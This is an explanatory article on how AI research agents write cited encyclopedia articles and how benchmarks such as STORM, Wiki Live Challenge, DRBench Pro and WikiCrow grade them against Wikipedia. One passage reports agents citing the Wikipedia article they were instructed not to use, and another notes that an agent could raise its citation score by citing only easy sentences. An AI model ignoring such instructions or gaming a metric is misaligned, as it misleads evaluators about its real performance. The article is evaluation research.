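# How well AI research agents write sourced encyclopedia articles, and how their work is checked

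## What a research agent does and what an encyclopedia article requires

A research agent is a language model that answers a question in many steps, searching the web, reading pages and writing a text with citations. A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to write replies to prompts, the instructions that users type. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and other companies sell research agents under the name "deep research". OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes the usual process, in which the user enters one prompt and the agent works for 5 to 30 minutes, then returns a report with citations.

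Encyclopedia articles are a hard but convenient test for a research agent. Wikipedia's volunteers have spent more than two decades writing rules for how articles must use sources, and they grade articles against those rules. Evaluators can apply the same rules to an agent's article, checking above all whether the cited sources support the text.

### From prompt to article

In an invented example, a user asks for a sourced encyclopedia article about the Ostrel Viaduct, a railway bridge that opened in 1887, partly collapsed in 1904 and carries a footpath today.

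A language model without tools can write an article at once, using patterns that training left in its parameters, the numbers that make up the model. People call this answering from memory. The article may well be correct, but the model consults no sources while it writes. It produces references from the same patterns, so a plausible author and title may match no real book. A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches passages that resemble the user's question and the model writes its reply from them. Most chatbots can now look things up in some such way. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *Deep Research*, a survey of the field, that this leaves the model a passive consumer of whatever the search returned. In a research agent, the model runs the searches itself and uses the results to decide what to search for next. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*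 (2026) describes this process as a loop of searching, reading and inferring that runs over many turns.

A research agent needs few tools. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces them to search, fetch and stop. Search sends a query to a search engine and returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, a web address and a short extract (a snippet). Fetch takes an address and returns the content of that page. Stop ends the work. The rest of the agent's work is text that the model writes between these actions.

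For the viaduct, the model would begin with a plan covering its location and purpose, design, construction, collapse, rebuilding, closure and present use. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a system in which anything beyond 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) drops out of that window. To keep the plan available throughout a long job, the lead agent saves it to a separate memory before doing anything else.

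The agent then searches. Anthropic instructs its agents to start with short, broad queries and narrow down later, so the first query might be just the viaduct's name. Suppose the results include a heritage register entry, a newspaper archive, a local history site and a railway society. The agent gets the opening date from the register entry, but the newspaper archive blocks automated visitors and the railway society has deleted its page. Yu and colleagues list both problems as routine errors of web fetching, along with video and other formats that a text tool cannot read. The agent can look for another copy or carry on with the two lines of the newspaper report shown in the search results.

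The agent's working text grows with every page it reads, so it has to take notes. *Deep Research Comparator* (2025) includes a simple agent with five permitted actions: plan, search, write or revise the draft, summarise the earlier turns, and deliver the final report. The summary replaces those turns in later steps. If the register gives 1887 as the opening date for goods trains only, and the model's summary omits that qualification, the agent loses it unless it opens the page again.

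Reading leads to more searching. If a page on the collapse mentions an official inquiry, the agent searches for the inquiry's report, and if the plan doesn't yet say who designed the new span, it searches for that too. Zhang and colleagues formalize this by making each new query depend on the plan, the current subtopic and the evidence so far. Larger systems divide the work among several agents. Anthropic's lead agent typically gives subtopics to three to five subagents, which search in parallel and report back, and it starts more if the findings leave gaps. Early versions put far too much effort into small questions, so the company added a scale to the instructions, ranging from one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact to more than ten subagents for complex research.

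Finally, the agent organizes its notes into an outline, writes the article and adds citations. OpenAI trained its model to cite specific sentences or passages from its sources. Anthropic's system passes the finished report and the source documents to a separate citation agent, which looks for the passage that supports each claim. In both designs a model produces the citations, so a link doesn't guarantee that the cited page contains the claim.

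### What Wikipedia asks of an article

English Wikipedia has barred editors from generating article text with language models since March 2026, with narrow exceptions, but its rules are still the most explicit description of a well-sourced article. Its three main content policies are verifiability, no original research and a neutral point of view.

Wikipedia's verifiability policy, as worded in April 2024, requires that readers be able to check that information comes from a reliable published source. Editors may not add a fact that nobody has published, even if they are certain of it. Quotations, contentious statements about living people, and anything another editor has challenged or is likely to challenge need an inline citation, placed in the text where the claim appears. The cited source must "directly support" the claim, meaning that the information is explicitly present in the source.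 Whoever adds the material must show this, and other editors may delete material that lacks such a citation.

A statement can be verifiable without being cited. Wikipedia's no original research policy gives the example that Paris is the capital of France, which nobody will dispute and for which sources plainly exist.

A reliable source has a reputation for checking facts and is independent of the subject. Peer-reviewed journals, university-level textbooks and established newspapers usually qualify. Personal websites, forum posts, content farms and open wikis usually do not, and Wikipedia's editors may not cite Wikipedia itself as a source for its articles. Judging reliability is difficult for an agent because search engines list all of these side by side. When OpenAI launched its agent, it warned that the agent may struggle to distinguish authoritative information from rumour.

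The ban on original research also covers new conclusions drawn from existing sources. If one source supports A and another supports B, an editor may not write "A and B, therefore C" unless a reliable source has already made that argument about the same topic. The policy's example is a sentence that mentions the United Nations' aim of keeping the peace alongside the 160 wars since its founding, which implies that the UN has failed. Adding "only" before the number makes the sentence imply success instead. Neither version is acceptable without a source that draws the comparison. Routine arithmetic, such as working out a person's age, is allowed.

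Companies build research agents to synthesise, and Zhang and colleagues describe the writing stage as fusing many sources into a coherent analysis. A client who orders a market report wants the agent to draw new conclusions from its sources. In an encyclopedia article, such a conclusion breaks a rule, even if the inference is good and every fact behind it has a sound citation.

To be neutral in Wikipedia's sense, an article should represent the majority view and significant minority views roughly as prominently as reliable sources do. It may leave out the views of tiny minorities. No single citation can show whether an article does this. Three accurate, well-sourced paragraphs on a fringe theory about the viaduct's collapse would still not be neutral, and a reviewer would need to know the literature as a whole to notice.

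Wikipedia's good article criteria turn these policies into a test with a pass or a fail. A volunteer nominates an article and a reviewer judges it on six points, which are the only ones that count:

- clear and correct prose that follows the main style guidelines;
- verifiability, with no original research, copyright violation or plagiarism;
- broad coverage, which means the main aspects of the topic without unnecessary detail;
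- neutrality;
- stability, meaning no continuing dispute among editors that changes the text from day to day;
- illustrations, where possible, with their copyright status in order.

The second point allows editors to place a citation as late as the end of the paragraph it covers. A reviewer may fail an article at once if it is far from meeting any of the six criteria or has many valid tags marking missing citations. Otherwise the reviewer usually gives the nominator a chance to fix faults first, so a Good Article has been through criticism and revision, whereas an agent normally delivers a first version. Featured Article is a higher grade with stricter criteria.

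*Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares agents' articles with recent Good Articles, leaves out stability and illustration because they make little sense for a text that a program has just produced. It breaks three of the other four points into 39 detailed writing criteria and tests the fourth, verifiability, claim by claim.

### Support and truth

For years, Wikipedia's verifiability policy said that "the threshold for inclusion is verifiability, not truth". Many outsiders took this to mean that Wikipedia did not care whether its articles were true, and the policy now words the principle differently. The Wikipedia essay *Verifiable but not false*, which is not binding, draws a more useful distinction between being true to the sources, so that every citation supports the text, and being true to the facts. An article should be both. It should not repeat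 a mistake from early reporting just because five newspapers did.

The viaduct example shows that whether a claim is true is separate from whether its cited source supports it. Suppose a newspaper reported seven deaths the morning after the collapse, and the inquiry later established four. If an article gives seven deaths and cites the newspaper, the source supports the figure, but the figure is false. If the article instead gives four deaths and cites the heritage register, which does not mention casualties, the figure is true but unsupported.

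Language models are prone to the second kind of fault because the right number may already be in their parameters. Yu and colleagues use the term "synthesis hallucination" for report text that is weakly grounded in the pages the agent retrieved, and they observe that it commonly fills a gap in the evidence with what the model learnt in training. A true statement with the wrong footnote is still a problem, because a reader who checks the footnote finds no support for the statement and cannot tell it from a false one without doing the research again.

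Support is also much easier to check than truth. A person can check support by comparing the claim with the cited page, even if they know nothing about railways. To check truth, they need expertise or a reference they trust. Wang and colleagues therefore compare each statement with its cited pages, and the agent's article with the facts in the human-written Wikipedia article. The second comparison assumes that Wikipedia is correct, which is reasonable for reviewed articles.

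### How a citation can fail

Citation faults differ widely in how serious they are and how much effort they take to find. The examples below all come from the imaginary article on the viaduct.

| Failure | Example | How a reviewer finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated source | The article cites H. Pell, *Bridges of the Ostrel Valley* (1962). No such book exists. | Searching a library catalogue |
| Dead link | The link leads to a page that the railway society deleted last year. | Opening the link, then looking for an archived copy |
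| Real source on another subject | The citation for the collapse leads to an inquiry into a different bridge. | Reading the title and opening lines |
| Real source without the claim | The article names the designer and cites the register, which describes the viaduct but names no designer. | Reading the whole source |
| Source with part of the claim | "The collapse killed four workmen and closed the line for two years." The source has the deaths and nothing about the closure. | Checking each half of the sentence separately |
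| Source that contradicts the claim | The article has the inquiry clearing the contractor. The inquiry's report blames him. | Reading the relevant passage closely |
| Unreliable source | An anonymous forum post supports the claim word for word. | Looking into who published it |
| No citation | The article puts the number of bricks at eleven million and gives no source. | Reading the article alone |

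A fabricated source and a dead link can look identical, since both may produce an error page, but fabrication is much more serious. The railway society's page did exist, and somebody may have kept a copy. Wikipedia's policy also tells editors to accept reliable sources that are expensive or hard to get, so a reliable book held in one distant archive is a good source. Automatic checkers have trouble with these cases, and Wang and colleagues give paywalled pages as one reason to treat their own support measure as supplementary.

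Graders can disagree about the middle rows of the table. Wang and colleagues count a statement only if its sources fully support it, so partial support and contradiction both score zero. They also report contradictions separately, which is sensible because a source that contradicts a claim and one that doesn't address it mislead a reader to different degrees. Graders can also disagree about which claims a citation covers. If a paragraph has four sentences and one citation at the end, as the Good Article criteria permit, Wang and colleagues apply the citation to all four sentences. A grader who applied it only to the last sentence would find three claims without a source.

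These choices affect any error rate, and so does the unit of counting. A rate per claim is the share of claims that fail, while a rate per article is the share of articles with at least one failed claim. Suppose ten articles of a hundred claims each contain ten unsupported claims in total. The rate per claim is 1 percent, but the rate per article is 10 percent if all ten are in one article and 100 percent if every article has one. Someone looking up a single date cares about the rate per claim, while an editor who has to approve whole articles cares about the rate per article. When articles are long, a low rate per claim can occur alongside a very high rate per article. The error rate also depends on which claims are counted. A citation support rate, the share of cited claims that their sources support, leaves out uncited claims, so an agent could improve its score by citing only the sentences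 it can easily source.

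## Benchmarks that compare agents with Wikipedia's reviewed articles

A citation support rate does not measure what an article leaves out. To find omissions, an evaluator needs a reference for what a full article would contain, and Wikipedia's reviewed articles can serve as one. The evaluator can then measure coverage, which is the share of the facts in the reference article that also appear in the generated one. Several benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method) compare agents with Wikipedia in this way.

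### STORM and the editors who judged it

In early 2024, before companies sold research agents, Shao, Jiang and colleagues at Stanford built STORM, a program that wrote a Wikipedia-style article from a title alone (*Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*). Earlier programs had mostly relied on a person to supply the source documents or the outline.

Most of STORM's process takes place before it writes the article. A language model lists topics related to the title, and STORM collects the tables of contents of their Wikipedia articles. The model uses these to propose five points of view on the subject. For the opening ceremony of the 2022 Winter Olympics, one might be that of an event planner, who would ask about transport and the budget, whereas a layperson would ask for basic information. A sixth point of view, the "basic fact writer", covers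 the basic facts.

For each point of view, the program then has the model play both a writer and an expert in a conversation. The writer asks a question. The expert turns it into search queries, discards results that fail a filter based on Wikipedia's guideline on reliable sources, and answers from the rest. The writer asks a follow-up question, and this continues for up to five rounds. Afterwards the model drafts an outline from memory, revises it using the conversations, and writes the article section by section with citations. When the model had to produce all its questions at once, with no follow-ups, STORM found about 40 different sources per article, against about 100 with the full procedure.

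To test STORM, Shao and her co-workers needed articles that their models could not have memorised. They built a collection called FreshWiki from the 100 most edited Wikipedia pages of each month from February 2022 to September 2023, keeping those that an automatic quality tool rated B-class (one grade below Good Article) or better. STORM wrote articles on 100 FreshWiki topics, and the group removed the original Wikipedia article from the search results.

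In the automatic scores, STORM did much better at matching section headings than at including the same named things, a pattern that later benchmarks repeated. Its outlines, drafted with GPT-4, scored 92.73% for how similar their headings were to those of the human-written articles. But STORM's versions included only 14.10% of the people, places and other named things in the human-written articles. GPT-4 reached 87.66% on headings with no research. A model can guess that an article about a disaster has a section on the aftermath without knowing anything about the disaster.

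Ten Wikipedia editors, each with at least 500 edits and more than a year of experience, compared STORM's articles on 20 topics with those of a simpler program that searched for the title and each section heading. Two editors read each pair. They preferred STORM in 26 of 40 comparisons and rated it higher for organisation (4.00 against 3.25 on a seven-point scale). Its lead on coverage (4.00 against 3.58) was not statistically significant, and the two programs scored about the same on verifiability (3.80 and 3.85). The editors often disagreed with one another, so the ratings are rough.

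After the ratings, the editors compared STORM's articles with the real Wikipedia pages and generally found them less informative, although one thought STORM's had more depth. Seven of the ten complained that the text sounded "emotional" or "unneutral", a tone STORM had picked up from its web sources. In more than half of the cases where an editor preferred the simpler program, the editor had also marked STORM down on verifiability. Shao and colleagues traced the low marks to STORM connecting facts that no source had connected. Under Wikipedia's rules that would be original research, and someone checking the citations one at a time could easily miss it.

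All ten editors still thought that STORM would help them research a subject before writing, and eight thought it would help them edit an article on a new topic. STORM remains a common point of comparison. In July 2026 Zhang, Hu and Ou (2026), in *GEIS*, used a model judge to score structure and content on 20 Wikipedia topics. STORM got 51.0 out of 70 and their own system got 58.8. They published no scores for the Wikipedia articles, so these results don't show how either program compares with Wikipedia. They also published no check of the citations.

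### Wiki Live Challenge

Wiki Live Challenge, from February 2026, uses stricter criteria for its reference articles and a much more detailed scoring method. Wang and colleagues collected English Wikipedia articles created between 1 March and 1 December 2025 and found 304 that had already passed Good Article review. They ranked these by number of references and depth of structure, dropped simple lists, and kept 100 articles in 15 subject areas. The recent dates reduce the risk that a model had seen the articles in training.

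Eleven systems wrote an article on each subject between 15 and 19 December 2025. Their instructions prohibited searching or reading Wikipedia. Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research, Google's newest agent at the time, cost about $1.57 per article, and LangChain's open-source research framework, running OpenAI's GPT-5, cost about $4.61.

The writing score is based on 39 criteria, of which 21 cover prose and style, 10 neutrality and 8 breadth. They include whether the opening section can stand alone as an overview, whether the article avoids promotional words such as "legendary", and whether it attributes opinions to the people who hold them. For each criterion, a model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compares the agent's article with the Good Article and must pick a winner, with no ties allowed. The score is the percentage of these comparisons that the agent wins, so a score of 50 would mean that the judge preferred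 the agent's article as often as the reviewed one.

For the factual scores, a cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, breaks both articles into single statements. Coverage is then

Coverage = (1/|F|) × Σ Fact(f, G)

where F is the list of facts in the Wikipedia article, |F| is their number, and G is the agent's article. For each fact f, the software finds the ten most relevant statements in the agent's article, and the model decides whether they state the fact. Fact(f, G) is 1 if they do. It is 0 if they are silent or if they contradict it. Had Wikipedia's article on the imaginary Ostrel Viaduct contained 120 facts and the agent's article stated 30 of them, coverage would be 25%.

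The second formula has the same shape:

Support = (1/|S|) × Σ Fact(s, R)

S is the list of the agent's statements, each paired with the pages it cites, and R is the text of those pages, which a program downloads. A statement s counts as 1 only if its pages fully support it. Both figures are averages over the 100 articles. The table gives Wang and colleagues' results, in percent, for eight of the eleven systems, all for articles written in December 2025.

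| System | Writing contests won | Coverage of Wikipedia's facts | Statements supported by cited pages | Statements contradicting Wikipedia | Statements contradicting cited pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research | 58.33 | 28.83 | 66.98 | 7.62 | 4.23 |
| LangChain with GPT-5 | 53.62 | 20.96 | 67.60 | 10.45 | 3.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 35.18 | 30.76 | 41.68 | 7.79 | 4.58 |
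| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 31.08 | 25.12 | 57.44 | 9.12 | 3.95 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 27.38 | 29.21 | 28.27 | 7.74 | 3.04 |
| Qwen-3-max Deep Research | 25.15 | 22.22 | 61.44 | 10.41 | 6.87 |
| LangChain with GPT-4.1 | 20.67 | 7.08 | 7.34 | 24.69 | 2.94 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 15.05 | 22.73 | no score | 9.89 | no score |

Wang's group concludes that a substantial gap separates agents from human-written articles. The best agent on coverage, Gemini 2.5 Pro, missed about seven facts in ten. On writing, the two leading systems won more than half of their comparisons with articles that had passed review, while the other nine won about a third or fewer. Most agents did badly on neutrality. GPT-5 in the LangChain framework won 54.20% of the neutrality comparisons and Gemini 3 Pro won 46.10%, but no other agent won more than 27.70%. Editors who reviewed STORM's articles had also complained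 about tone.

Gemini 3 Pro won 67.12% of the contests on breadth, though its articles contained under 29% of Wikipedia's facts. Both results are possible because a judge scores breadth by whether an article addresses the main aspects of its topic, gives each major subtopic a section and stays on the subject, all of which can be assessed from the article's general shape. Coverage of Wikipedia's facts depends on the details, where the agents lose most of their points. STORM similarly matched Wikipedia's headings but few of its names.

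As an example from the benchmark, Wang and colleagues listed the facts in the Good Article "Parasitic Ant" in order and marked which systems had stated each one. The systems did well on the section about methods and poorly on the more specialised sections about defence and phylogeny (the ants' evolutionary relationships). All of them gave the general definitions, but none gave the precise quantities, such as the number of genes, and they missed much of the specialist vocabulary.

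The share of writing contests the systems won also varied by subject, averaging 16.6% in history and 18.9% in mathematics, but 41.8% in natural sciences and 56.2% in philosophy and religion. The 100 articles were spread over 15 subject areas, so some of these averages rest on very few articles. Agents did better on popular subjects, with a moderate correlation of 0.48 between their results and the Wikipedia article's page views. The article's length and the number of facts in it made almost no difference. The paper's explanation is that popular subjects have more accessible material on the web.

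Outright contradiction of a cited source is fairly rare in these articles. GPT-5's cited pages failed to support about 32% of its statements but contradicted only 3.14%. In most of the other unsupported cases, the page apparently did not address the statement, supported only part of it, or could not be opened. The articles contradict Wikipedia more often, at a rate of 7.62% for the best system. The usual causes are probably invented facts or poor sources, although the method cannot detect cases in which Wikipedia itself is wrong. GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate of contradicting its own sources but the highest rate of contradicting Wikipedia, 24.69%.

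### Weaknesses in the design

The writing scores depend on a model's judgment. To test possible judges, human annotators compared ten pairs of articles on all 39 criteria, without seeing the references or knowing the order of the articles. Of the six models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the annotators on 83.59% of the 390 decisions, GPT-5 on 80.67%, and a small Qwen model, the weakest, on 72.31%.

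Agreement of 84% is respectable, but it can overstate a judge's accuracy when one side usually wins. If the annotators preferred Wikipedia on 70% of the criteria, a judge that always chose Wikipedia would agree with them 70% of the time. Ten pairs are also too few to show whether the judge favours articles by related models, which matters because the judge and the first-placed agent both come from Google. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 58.33 is good evidence that it writes better than an agent scoring 31, but weak evidence that it writes better than Wikipedia's editors. Blind grading by human experts, the method used for the gene articles of a system called WikiCrow, avoids relying on a model as the judge.

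Some of the agents also read Wikipedia despite the ban. Perplexity's agent cited the article it was competing against for 33.77% of its statements, Gemini 3 Pro for 23.35% and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 14.74%. Grok and Doubao never cited it. Before calculating coverage, Wang and colleagues removed every statement that cited the original article. This is a sensible precaution, but agents still get credit for facts they copied from Wikipedia and attributed to Wikipedia's own sources, and they lose credit for facts they cited to Wikipedia but could have found elsewhere.

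The paper describes no such filter for the writing contests. Nearly a quarter of the statements in the winning system's articles cited the text that the judge compared them with. STORM's evaluators avoided most of the problem by removing the original article from the search results, which they could do because they controlled the search engine. The paper's researchers had no such control over commercial agents and could only ask them not to use the original article.

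Paywalled pages distort the support figures because the downloading program cannot open them, so the checker cannot confirm the statements that cite them. An agent that cites a subscription journal may therefore score worse than one that cites a lower-quality free website.

The score also depends on how much a system cites. The paper attributes GPT-4.1's 7.34% to how few citations it wrote, and suggests that Perplexity scored low because it cited only some of the pages it had retrieved. Neither figure shows that the citations present were bad, because a wrong citation, a missing one and an unreadable page all lower the same score. Figures from other benchmarks vary accordingly. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) lists rates from 78% to 94% on one and a best citation quality of 65% on another.

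Coverage has the most serious limitation, because it gives no credit for true, well-sourced facts that the Wikipedia article leaves out. How much this matters depends on how much any one article omits, which an October 2026 experiment helps to estimate. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) had six versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, write biographies without searching. A program checked each claim against web search results, and then against the subject's article in a 2023 copy of English Wikipedia. The Wikipedia articles supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web supported. Nearly all the claims that Wikipedia supported also had web support.

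Some of the extra claims were padding. When asked about a garden designer it lacked information about, one version wrote that garden designers consider the climate, which the web supports but which is useless in a biography. But padding accounts for little of the difference. The untrained version's biographies averaged 12.0 claims supported by the web and 5.5 supported by Wikipedia. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the web-supported average only to 10.6.

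The two-fifths figure is rough. The checker looked only at short passages of each Wikipedia article, and when two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, they confirmed about 78% of its verdicts that Wikipedia did not support a claim. The biographies also included little-known people, whose Wikipedia articles may be short. A Good Article is fuller and would probably support more of the claims. Even so, the choice of reference changed the ranking. Two of the trained versions scored below the untrained one when checked against the web but above it when checked against Wikipedia.

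A coverage score of 30.76% on Wiki Live Challenge therefore does not mean that the agent found 30.76% of what was worth knowing. It may have found other things, and the score cannot separate useful additions from filler. The benchmark also has no human score for comparison, because it lacks a second human-written article on each subject. Two competent editors working independently would choose different facts. Their overlap would surely be above 30%, since the facts the agent missed include things as basic to a specialist article as its numbers, but whether it would be nearer 50% or 80% is unknown.

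### Scores for later models

The published Wiki Live Challenge results include no systems later than December 2025. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 13 October 2026) reports more recent coverage figures. It also takes its reference from Wikipedia but uses it differently.

The benchmark starts from a subject's Wikipedia page and follows links up to three steps away, producing a tree of related subjects. A model, Claude Opus 4.8, picks ten branches that belong together and writes a research request about their common theme, without listing the subjects on them. The agent sees only this request. Each link becomes a yes-or-no test of whether the agent's report covers the relationship between the two linked subjects. A model judge marks each test and counts partial coverage as no coverage. The benchmark has 144 requests and 44,102 tests.

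Huang and colleagues base their scoring on the structure of the tree. The breadth score gives each of the ten branches equal weight. The depth score is higher when a report follows a chain of related subjects outward, and lower when a link in the middle is missing. The overall score for a request is the square root of breadth times depth, so a report with 40% breadth and 60% depth scores 49%. Selected results from October 2026 follow, in percent.

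| Agent | Breadth | Depth | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 with web search | 53.09 | 61.91 | 57.04 |
| Grok 4.5 with web search | 49.06 | 53.69 | 50.98 |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 45.77 | 54.32 | 49.45 |
| Qwen3.8 Max, searching only a copy of Wikipedia | 46.62 | 50.37 | 47.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 43.13 | 53.96 | 47.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with web search | 42.65 | 49.44 | 45.50 |
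| Qwen3.8 Max with web search | 31.08 | 44.09 | 36.53 |

OpenAI's o3 Deep Research scored 25.12% on Wiki Live Challenge and 49.45% on DRBench Pro. Most of that difference must come from how the tests measure coverage, so these numbers don't show that coverage has doubled since December 2025. On DRBench Pro, Claude Opus 5 is 7.6 points ahead of o3, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model than o3, is slightly behind it. These gaps don't reflect the models alone, because o3 ran inside a dedicated research product and the other two were ordinary models with web search switched on.

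In the Qwen results, one group of models had no access to the live web and searched a fixed copy of English Wikipedia from July 2026, the encyclopedia from which the test was built. No model in that group covered half of the material, so an agent can search the test's source and still omit most of what the test checks for. Qwen3.8 Max did best, and it did much better with the copy than with its own web search. The test is partly at fault, since an agent that receives only a broad request cannot know which ten branches the benchmark covers. A Good Article on a named subject is a fairer test in that respect.

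Three experts rated 72 of the reports for overall quality, and their ranking of the reports on each topic closely matched the benchmark's, with a correlation of 0.833. The absolute percentages are less dependable. When Huang and colleagues had a different model, Kimi K2.6, build the trees, requests and tests for ten cases, Claude Opus 5 fell from 56.84% to 40.20% and Grok 4.5 from 51.25% to 37.63%. Claude's lead over Grok shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6, so it may have benefited from the original test, which an earlier Claude model wrote. The four agents compared ranked in the same order on both versions.

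## Experts grading machine-written and human-written sentences blind

Language models assign the scores on Wiki Live Challenge and DRBench Pro. In 2024 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI systems for biology, instead hired biologists to check a shuffled list of statements about human genes against the cited sources. The biologists did not know which statements came from Wikipedia and which came from WikiCrow, FutureHouse's article-writing program. In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) reported that the cited sources supported WikiCrow's statements more often than Wikipedia's. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment.

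FutureHouse chose genes because Wikipedia covers them thinly and biologists constantly need to look them up, since experiments often produce lists of unfamiliar ones. In *WikiCrow*, Rodriques (2023) counted 19,255 human genes that carry the instructions for a protein. Only 3,639 of them had a Wikipedia article longer than a stub (a short, incomplete entry).

### How PaperQA2 writes a gene article

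WikiCrow relies on PaperQA2, a research agent that searches scientific papers rather than the open web. At each step, a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, chooses among four tools, which it can use in any order and more than once.

PaperQA2's paper search tool sends the model's keywords to services such as Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, which return 12 candidate papers by default. PaperQA2 skips any paper whose full text it cannot get and splits the rest into passages, one per section where possible.

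The evidence tool ranks the passages twice. Software first converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, and picks the 25 passages closest to the question. A language model then reads each of these passages separately, briefly summarizes whatever bears on the question, and scores the passage's relevance out of ten. The scores set the final order. This is expensive, but it lets the agent consider much more text than would fit comfortably in a single prompt.

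A third tool follows citations. It starts from any paper whose summary scored eight or more and collects that paper's references and the papers that cite it. If there are several starting papers, the tool keeps only candidates connected to at least a third of them.

The last tool writes the answer. The model receives the best summaries, usually 15, with instructions to cite only those and to reply "I cannot answer" if they are insufficient. It doesn't have access to the papers at this stage, so a mistake in a summary can end up in the article.

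WikiCrow queries PaperQA2 four times for each gene, about its structure, function, interactions and clinical significance, and each answer becomes a section. GPT-4 Turbo adds an overview. The clinical section of the FAM83H article, for example, links mutations in the gene to an inherited disorder that leaves tooth enamel soft and thin, and cites two papers. The average article was 1,219 words long, took just over eight minutes to generate and cost $4.48.

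Skarlinski's group tested PaperQA2 on 248 multiple-choice questions whose answers appear in the body of a recent paper but not in its abstract. They added 101 of the questions after making most of their engineering changes, and PaperQA2 was about as accurate on these as on the earlier ones. On the questions it answered, PaperQA2 was right 85.2% of the time, compared with 73.8% for nine people who had or were working towards a doctorate in biology or a related science. Over all the questions, PaperQA2 and the people scored about the same, at 66.0% and 67.7%, because PaperQA2 left about a fifth unanswered. Its accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers removed the step that summarises and scores passages.

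The group also had to fix gene mix-ups, since many genes have similar names. *Journey to superhuman performance on scientific tasks* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes an internal check from February 2024 that found nine faults in 40 articles. The model had attached a finding to the wrong gene in six cases, misread a table in two, and mistaken a reference list for part of the text in one. The group changed the evidence tool so that each summary included the name of the gene it described, and switched to software that reads tables better. In the later blind test, graders' notes pointed to only two gene mix-ups in 171 statements. The improvement is probably real, but its size is unclear because the first figure seems to be a count per article and the second a count per statement.

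### The blind test

The researchers drew 300 genes at random from those with proper Wikipedia articles and sampled 500 statements from these articles. The statements covered 240 genes. The researchers had WikiCrow write an article on each of the 240 and matched every Wikipedia statement with a random WikiCrow statement about the same gene. Then they removed the formatting and replaced all references with numbers in the same style.

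Four expert researchers, all outside contractors, each received 200 statements. They earned $10 for each one they graded, plus a bonus of $10 each if they graded more than 50 by a deadline. They had to grade the list in order, to prevent them from picking the easy ones. The analysis excluded statements graded out of sequence, which left 375 gradings.

A statement was a stretch of text ending at a citation or a paragraph break, and it could contain several sentences. If one sentence was unsupported, the whole statement failed. Graders judged whether the statement had a citation and whether it was correct according to the cited source, regardless of whether it was true in general.

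| | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Statements graded | 189 | 186 |
| Statements left after removing those marked "not applicable" | 171 | 169 |
| Cited and supported | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| Cited but unsupported | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| Uncited | 3.5% | 13.6% |
| Citation support rate (supported, among cited) | 86.1% | 71.2% |
| Unsupported because of faulty reasoning | 12 | 26 |
| Unsupported because of the wrong citation | 10 | 16 |
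| Unsupported but trivial | 1 | 0 |

The citation support rates differ by about 15 points. Given the number of statements, the margin of error for the true difference runs from 6 to 24 points, so the study is good evidence that WikiCrow was ahead on these pages but gives only a rough estimate of its lead.

After the grading, FutureHouse's researchers sorted the 65 unsupported statements themselves into reasoning errors and attribution errors. A reasoning error was a statement that contradicted its sources, went too far beyond them, or had no support in any of them. An attribution error was a statement that another source in the article probably supported, or one whose citation was too broad, such as a link to an entire database. Reasoning errors account for most of WikiCrow's lead, and the difference in attribution errors could be due to chance. The researchers do not describe this sorting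 as blind, and a developer has some room for judgment in deciding whether a rival's sentence "over-extrapolates".

Skarlinski and colleagues limit their conclusion to this kind of system. They expect that a model such as GPT-4 would often invent things if it wrote about genes without access to papers.

### How much the result shows

Tilman Bayer reviewed the study for Wikipedia's community newspaper, the *Signpost*, in *Article-writing AI is less "prone to reasoning errors (or hallucinations)" than human*. Bayer pointed out that the graders worked to a looser standard than Wikipedia's. They could pass general background that was missing from a sentence's source as long as it was "undergraduate biology student common knowledge". Wikipedia's exception for obvious facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, is much narrower.

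The same rule applied to WikiCrow and Wikipedia, so it could have produced WikiCrow's lead only if WikiCrow wrote more of this background. That is possible, since language models tend to explain terms, but the researchers did not report how many statements passed this way. The rule for uncited statements favoured WikiCrow more clearly, because graders marked down any statement about biology that had no citation, and Wikipedia does not require one for every statement. The citation support rate avoids this problem and is the better figure for comparing the two.

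Graders also made mistakes, and they disagreed on nine of the 40 statements that more than one of them graded. Random mistakes would tend to make the difference between the two sources look smaller, so they are not a reason to doubt that WikiCrow was ahead. It would be a bigger problem if graders recognised the style of a language model. The researchers hid the references well, but they describe no test of whether graders could tell a language model's prose from a person's.

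A support rate also doesn't measure whether a statement was worth making. The pairing matched statements by gene, not by subject, so a grader might compare a precise figure in Wikipedia with a vague remark in WikiCrow that a protein "plays a crucial role" in some process. The vague remark is easier to support. Wiki Live Challenge found that agents' articles omitted most of the specific facts in reviewed articles, but nobody made that comparison for WikiCrow. WikiCrow's articles were longer than Wikipedia's on average (1,219 words against 890), but that doesn't show whether they omitted such facts.

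The human-written articles were also a fairly weak comparison. The researchers excluded stubs but did not select for quality, and Bayer notes that the volunteer group that once maintained Wikipedia's gene articles is inactive, so many of these pages may have had little attention for years. WikiCrow beat the existing articles, which matters to a biologist who needs one, but the study does not show that it would beat those Wikipedia rates as Good Articles.

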